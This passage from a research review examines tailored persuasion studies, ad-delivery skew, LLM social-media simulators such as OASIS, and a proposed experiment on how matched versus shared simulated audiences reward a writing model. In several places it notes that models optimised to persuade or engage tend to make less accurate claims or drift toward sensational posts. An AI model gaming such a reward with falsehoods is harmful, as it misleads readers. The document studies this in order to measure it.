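Argyle and colleagues found another reason why written tailoring may achieve little. When they had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, the tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments. GPT-4 had changed the presentation more than the arguments. For the bridge, this would be like addressing one post to nurses and another to bus drivers but giving both the same three reasons to repair it.

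Tailoring messages to more of the reader's traits added little. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, one trait worked as well as several, and Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant difference between messages based on one trait and on nine. If one trait such as party affiliation captures most of the useful variation, a panel that includes it could detect much of the benefit of such tailoring, but El and Zou's demographic profiles omit party affiliation.

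Even selecting content based on real responses doesn't always help. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that Tappin and colleagues' targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad. But when the researchers chose which of several issues to raise with each person, targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad.

Conversation also makes the comparison less clear, because people reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged seven turns, so even a model given no personal information beforehand could respond to what the person had just said. The extra 0.43 points therefore measure only the benefit of having the information in advance, not the whole benefit of adapting to someone. Williams and colleagues' chatbot likewise identified many susceptible users just by talking to them.

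Other techniques made a bigger difference in those experiments. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinion 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model trained to persuade might therefore learn to give everyone many unreliable factual claims before it learned to tailor its content.

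### Engagement without persuasion

All five experiments in the table measured opinions, whereas a social media ranker predicts actions such as likes and replies. A post telling east-bank Catholics that the city wants their church empty may get thousands of angry shares from people who already believed it. The post would do well on a feed, but a persuasion experiment would show no effect on these people because their opinions hadn't changed.

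Persuasive content can also fail to engage. A careful 200-word argument may change the minds of paid participants who have to read it, but people scrolling through a feed may not read past the first line. Small persuasive effects are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a generic audience understates the reward for tailored posts.

Conversation length in Hackenburg and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring engagement. People could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average. This average covers all the conversations, so it doesn't show whether tailoring kept people talking longer.

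Matching people with existing content raised total engagement in the trials on TipTop and Freadom, which supports the idea that a ranker can find an audience for each version. Neither trial involved writing new content for users, so they don't show whether a model that knows the reader can write a post that gets more clicks than a good generic one.

Engagement should be easier to optimise than persuasion in at least one respect, because a feed records every like and reply. David Rand, who worked on the ad study with Tappin, told MIT News that a company selling goods can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. Like the company, a ranker can use data on who responds to an outrage post about the bridge, even if nobody knows whether the post persuades people.

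### How Facebook found an audience for each ad

Political ads provide direct evidence that a delivery system can match messages to identities without help from the writer. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $13,000 on Facebook ads for Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and voting in general. Facebook doesn't report how many Democrats see an ad, so the researchers built lists of North Carolina voters in which a person's region indicated their party. They ran all the ads at the same time, each with the same audience and budget.

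About 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 39% for the Trump ad and 47% for the neutral one, so the matching was far from perfect.

Even so, a match of this quality can noticeably affect engagement. Suppose an ad gets clicks from 10% of Democrats and 2% of everyone else. Its click-through rate would be 5.8% with the neutral ad's audience and 7.5% with the Sanders ad's audience. The click rates are invented, but Ali and colleagues measured the audiences.

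Facebook also charged more to show political ads to people on the opposing side. On the first day of one test with a conservative audience, a thousand showings cost $15.39 for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad, so the same money bought 40% more showings for Trump. After a week of another test, reaching a thousand liberals had cost $21 with the Sanders ad and more than $40 with the Trump ad.

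People's reactions to the ads can't fully explain this. Ali and colleagues also ran ads that looked identical to users and led them all to the same neutral page about voting. When Facebook's software checked the links, however, it found a copy of the Sanders or Trump campaign site. Facebook still delivered the ads along political lines and charged up to one and a half times as much to reach the opposing side, so it must have based part of its decision on the linked page.

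If a system can judge from a new post's content who is likely to care about it, the post doesn't first have to do well with a trial audience of random users. Tailored posts may be especially easy to match to users because they often name the group they are for.

The matching also depends on what the platform knows about its users. Among people who had donated to political campaigns, the three ads reached similar audiences. Ali and colleagues suspect this was because Facebook had too little information about the donors. The political skew was also weaker when the target audience was large, perhaps because Facebook could find enough interested people of either party.

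These were the researchers' own ads on Facebook as it was in 2019, and ordinary posts are shown without payment. But X's scoring also puts a post at a disadvantage with users who seem unlikely to respond. A campaign that wants to change minds may pay more to reach its opponents, but training a model only on engagement would give it little reward for writing for them.

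## How to put a ranker into the simulation and test the difference

Several simulators already decide which simulated user gets which post, so researchers can build on them to test personalised matching in an engagement simulation. Their makers wanted to study platforms, and none of them seems to have compared what a writing model learns from a matched audience with what it learns from a shared one.

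### Simulators that already route posts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built a simulator with up to a million users, each played by a language model. In its version of X, the ranker orders posts from accounts a user follows by their number of likes. It picks strangers' posts by comparing them with the user's profile and recent activity, with a preference for new posts and popular authors. In its version of Reddit, a post's position depends on a "hot score":

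$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,\,1)\big) + \text{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

Here u and d are the post's upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. If a post has more upvotes than downvotes, a tenfold increase in its net votes makes up for being 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, older. The formula doesn't depend on who is reading, so if nurses and students vote for the death-trap post, it also rises above the page 14 post in the engineer's feed.

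OASIS therefore includes both a rough form of personalised matching and a feed controlled by something close to a generic audience. But Yang and colleagues used the two to study different things, so their results don't show how the two compare.

Later simulators changed other parts. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users of X or the Chinese platform Weibo, using language models trained on real users' actions. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of a short-video platform that builds on OASIS but uses formulas to decide how viewers react. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes RecLoop, which simulates people choosing products on Amazon.

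| Simulator | What the ranker uses | Who reacts | Do creators learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, X version | Follow links, likes, text, profiles and recent activity | Language models with profiles | No, users write posts but get no training from the responses |
| OASIS, Reddit version | Votes and age of post | Language models with profiles | No |
| PolicySim | Follow links, profiles and past behaviour, plus headlines for everyone | Language models trained on real behaviour | No, the platform's policy learns instead |
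| Short-video twin | 50 numbers for each user and each video | Formulas | No, though a language model can plan a creator's campaign |
| RecLoop | Each user's past choices | Language models with profiles based on real purchases | It has no creators |

Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Autonomous Information Seeking*. The field also includes CreAgent, a 2025 simulator modelled on YouTube, in which simulated creators decide what to make next based on the response to their earlier work. This is closer to what is needed to test the two claims, but CreAgent is designed to evaluate rankers over the long run, not to compare them with a shared audience.

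Real creators may respond to routing too. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports on a three-week test on a large short-video platform. Across hundreds of topics, there was a correlation of 0.2 between how often the platform showed videos on a topic and how many new ones creators made. This correlation is weak, and the influence could run the other way, because the platform has more to show on topics with more videos.

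### Results for niche and broad content

RecLoop has the most relevant results on niche content. In each of 15 cycles, the ranker offers every user a list of products, and a language model picks one. The researchers then retrain the ranker on those picks. RecLoop compares two conventional rankers with two generative ones, which write out a short code for the next product as a language model writes the next word. With the generative rankers, each user's recommendations generally stayed more varied, and different users' recommendations grew similar more slowly. Larger generative rankers were also less likely to lose access to niche products.

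Recommendations also narrowed more when the codes reflected who had bought what than when they reflected a product's description. The researchers suggest that buying patterns introduce a bias towards popular products. A ranker for a writing experiment should therefore probably use the text of a post, which it would need for new posts anyway. But RecLoop's users always pick something, so its results can't show how often a product would interest nobody.

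In the largest OASIS experiment, Yang and colleagues took four true news stories, invented a false version of each, and had the same simulated accounts post both versions to a million users. On all four topics, users then wrote more posts resembling the false version than the true one. This fits the idea that sensational posts do well on a matched feed, but the experiment had only four pairs of stories and no shared audience for comparison. It also measured resemblance by counting shared words, so a post correcting the false story would have counted as resembling it.

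*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) compared showing posts only to a user's connections with also sending them to similar users or adding new connections. Recommendations generally made opinions more spread out and more extreme, with differences of up to 0.12 on the paper's measures. However, recommended posts also reached more people, so the comparison can't separate the effect of matching from that of extra exposure. The paper also measured opinions, not which posts did well.

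The short-video twin comes closest to separating broad appeal from personal taste. Each video has a "hook strength", and a viewer swipes away at once if it is too weak. If the viewer stays, the match between their 50 numbers and the video's affects how long they watch and whether they respond. A death-trap video would have a strong hook, while a video about page 14 would closely match a few people. But the designers wrote the formulas that determine how much each of these matters, so an experiment on the twin would largely reproduce their assumptions. The formulas also can't process a new post's text directly, so something else would first have to convert it into a hook strength and 50 numbers.

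### Obstacles to adding a ranker

A ranker trained on simulated readers learns their tastes, including any that real people don't share. If the model playing the readers engages more with posts containing a certain phrase, the ranker will learn to send those posts to everyone. Retraining after every cycle could make this worse. OASIS partly avoids the problem by using TwHIN-BERT, a language model trained on more than 7 billion real tweets, to compare texts. However, such a ranker may miss what the simulated readers respond to.

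Visible like counts can add another error. When Yang and colleagues gave comments one dislike at the start, simulated users tended to add more dislikes, whereas real people had tended to offset it. A niche post first shown to someone outside its audience could therefore do much worse in the simulation than on a real platform. Hiding the counts would prevent this.

A ranker also needs readers with different tastes, and persona collapse may leave too few differences for it to use. In Li and colleagues' simulation with random feeds, users had only an age, a gender and a level of education. The largest demographic difference was that users with a doctorate engaged with news about 21% more often than those with some high school, but adding two news posts to every feed raised engagement with news more than eightfold. A ranker that used only those three traits would have gained almost nothing from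 matching news to readers.

Simulated users may also respond too readily. *SimUSER* tells the model how picky each user is, to counter language models' bias towards positive reactions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, argue that current simulated users respond realistically in the short term but don't show fatigue or changing preferences. Fatigue may have limited the sharing of toxic posts on TipTop, and simulated users who never tire could make a steady supply of outrage look more rewarding than it is.

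The amount of computation grows with the number of readers. A panel of 10,000 would include about ten people from a niche of one in a thousand, but it would make ten million comparisons for a training set the size of El and Zou's. The million-user OASIS run activated about 1% of its users at each of 60 steps, or about 600,000 activations in total, and took up to a week on 24 A100 graphics processors. At that pace, ten million comparisons could take four months, though newer hardware and shorter prompts would help. A ranker can reduce the computation because only the users it picks have to read the post.

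Even a working ranker may seem to have no effect if a limit on users' actions hides the difference. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) compared a ranked feed with a chronological one in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. The feeds produced about the same activity when simulated users could take at most 12 actions per session. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, users averaged 16.91 actions with the ranked feed and 15.60 with the chronological one.

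Those figures were implausibly high for a feed of ten posts, so Sarangi and colleagues prompted the users to behave more realistically. Activity fell to about two actions per session with the strongest prompt, and the difference between the feeds shrank or disappeared. More of the difference remained with a larger language model. A simulation may therefore show no difference because of an action limit, a prompt or a weak model.

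Leaving instructions out of the prompt doesn't solve this. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that simulated Weibo users engaged differently when the prompt described what most people do, and they warn that a default prompt isn't a neutral control.

### Can X's small model score a new post?

X trained its released small model on real behaviour, so the model might seem to solve the problem of the simulator's tastes. The download is about 3 GB, and the model runs retrieval and ranking together, according to xAI's *x algorithm* (2026).

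However, it probably can't usefully score newly written posts. Machine Learning At Scale explains that the program turns a user's history into positions in a lookup table and chooses from a collection of posts whose vectors X has already calculated. The model identifies a post by its ID and its author's ID and doesn't use the text. A post that a language model has just written has no learned entry in the table. If experimenters assigned arbitrary entries, the page 14 post and the death-trap post would get different scores for reasons unrelated to their content.

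Researchers could try to train another model to predict a post's vector from its text, using posts in X's collection as examples, but that would be a research project in itself and would need the original text of those posts. Comparing texts, as OASIS does, is simpler and works on any new post.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and its numbers are only suggestions. It trains copies of one writing model in the same way, except for how simulated readers score their posts. Using Qwen3-8B would allow comparison with El and Zou's results.

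The readers are 500 simulated users with profiles based on real people's histories. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) built such users from records of films, games and books, and found that their preferences matched the real people's in some respects but not others. The sample should include at least 25 users with each special interest, so that even small niches are represented.

The model writes 8,000 posts in 1,000 groups of eight. The table shows the four ways of scoring them.

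| Condition | Who reads a post | What the post earns |
|---|---|---|
| Panel majority | All 500 users | Everything if most prefer it to one rival, otherwise nothing |
| Choose-one vote | All 500 users | The number who pick it from its group of eight |
| Random routing | About 62 users, drawn at random | Its engagements |
| Learned routing | The users for whom the ranker picks it from its group | Its engagements, or its engagement rate |

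In the two routed conditions, each user has one slot per group and can engage with the post or scroll past it. Readers can also abstain in the choose-one vote. Random and learned routing differ only in how the experimenters fill the slots, so comparing them measures the effect of matching. Random routing also estimates a panel average, so comparing it with the majority vote measures the effect of the voting rule alone.

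Outside the majority condition, the writer should learn from every post in proportion to its score. If the experimenters kept only the best post of every eight, posts with small, loyal audiences would disappear from the training data even with perfect matching. The experimenters should run learned routing separately for total engagement and engagement rate. The rate version also needs a minimum audience size, because a rate favours very small audiences.

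Each condition runs once with a fixed topic, where all eight posts in a group cover the same article, as in El and Zou's contests. It runs again with a free topic, where the writer picks from a varied list of articles and each group mixes subjects. The writer could then cover a bee disease instead of the bridge. A difference that appears only with free topics would suggest that matching rewards niche subjects more than niche ways of writing about the news.

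The extra runs for engagement rate bring the total to ten conditions. Training three models in each would give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. A routed run requires 500,000 readings and a voting run requires four million, because every voter reads all eight posts. The ranker, the readers and the judge of the final posts should be different language models, so that one model's quirks can't influence all three.

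The experimenters should run two small checks before any training. In one, they show readers the same posts twice and test whether a ranker is better than the posts' overall popularity at predicting who responds. If it isn't, the readers have no usable tastes and the main experiment would be pointless. In the other, they write a fixed set of posts and score it under all the rules, which tests the two claims directly.

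### What to measure

A post can be sensational, niche and tailored to an identity all at once, so it needs a separate label for each trait. Human raters who don't know which run a post came from could judge whether it is sensational and whether it is tailored. Whether a post is niche depends on who responds to it, so the experimenters could show a sample of the final posts to a fresh set of users and measure how much of each post's engagement comes from the most responsive tenth.

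Researchers should report both the average harm rate and the rate among users in the worst-affected group, because an average can hide harm to a small group. The harm rate is the share of showings in which the post contains a falsehood, dangerous advice or an attack on a group.

The harm rate measured in the worst-looking group tends to be too high, because a group can look worst partly by chance. Suppose the experimenters check 50 showings in each of twenty groups, and the true harm rate is 2% in every group. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 6% or more. The experimenters should therefore use half the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its harm rate.

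The next table shows what different results would mean. Broad sensational posts need to be compared with sober posts that also have broad appeal. Without that comparison, a rise in niche posts would look like support for the first claim, because it would reduce the share of every other kind of post.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Broad sensational posts have a smaller advantage over broad sober ones under learned routing than under random routing | Supports the claim that a generic audience overstates their reward |
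| Their advantage is as large or larger under learned routing | Counts against that claim |
| Niche or tailored posts do better, relative to broad sober ones, under learned routing than under random routing | Supports the claim that a generic audience understates their reward |
| They do no better, although the ranker passed the check on tastes | Counts against that claim |
| Random and learned routing agree, but the majority vote differs from both | The voting rule causes the distortion, not the shared audience |
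| The choose-one vote gives much the same posts as learned routing | A large panel could replace the ranker |

These comparisons apply both to how much engagement the fixed posts get and to how common each kind of post becomes after training. The two results could differ, because a tailored post might get a lot of engagement under learned routing while the writer never learns to produce one. A claim might also hold for the engagement rate but not for total engagement, as it can in the worked example, so the results for each need to be reported separately.

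If learned routing lowers the average harm rate but raises it in the worst-affected group, the matched feed will look safer in an ordinary test while some users get worse posts than before. The experiment by Williams and colleagues makes this plausible, but no one has shown it for social media posts.

### Checking the simulation against people

All of this measures simulated readers, so the results matter only as far as those readers resemble people. In November 2026, Li and colleagues compared their simulation with a 2024 field experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations to include more news for real users. GPT-4o-mini played the simulation's 13,835 users, some of whom got two or four extra news posts in each feed of forty.

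| Experiment | Rise in news as a share of the feed | Rise in news as a share of watching or engagement | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Simulation, two extra posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four extra posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The raw effects went in the same direction as in the human experiment but were smaller, partly because the simulated users got less extra news. Li and colleagues describe the results as closely aligned after dividing by the amount of news added, which is fair for two extra posts. With four, which is closer to what people got on YouTube, the effect per point of added news was 18% lower than in the human experiment. At the human rate, that much extra news would have produced a rise of 13.4 points instead of 10.98.

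The outcomes also differed, since Yu and colleagues counted videos watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. Some of the agreement could be luck, and the change of platform could explain part of the shortfall. Li and colleagues also left out 1,165 simulated users who never engaged with anything. An experiment on engagement rates would have to include those users, since people who scroll past everything are part of the audience.

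The effect of post order in the same simulation looks less realistic. Moving the two news posts from random positions to the top of the feed raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of all engagement. In the unmodified feeds, the first three of forty posts received 70% of engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but Li and colleagues warn that language models have their own tendency to neglect parts of a long text. Showing simulated users one post at a time, as in the routed conditions above, would avoid this.

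The YouTube comparison tests whether simulated users respond to more news, but it can't test matching because the simulated feeds were random and Li and colleagues compared average effects.

Testing matching requires records of individual people. Researchers could build each simulated user from the first part of a real person's history, then have it react to items that person saw later. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* does something similar for online shopping, checking whether simulated users reproduce real people's actions and the way their sessions end. To test matching, the simulation should predict who responds to each post as well as its overall popularity. It should then reproduce the covariance term from the worked example, which is the gap between a post's response rate among chosen viewers and its response rate among random viewers.

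The last test needs a platform that sometimes shows items at random, as Kuaishou did. Kuaishou's records include individual histories, but the items are videos. Upworthy's archive has headlines shown at random, but only total clicks for each headline. A good test for a writing model would need written posts, individual histories and some random showings. Without such data, researchers could at least recruit engineers, nurses and people from other communities, show them posts from the trained models, and check whether each group responds as its simulated members did.
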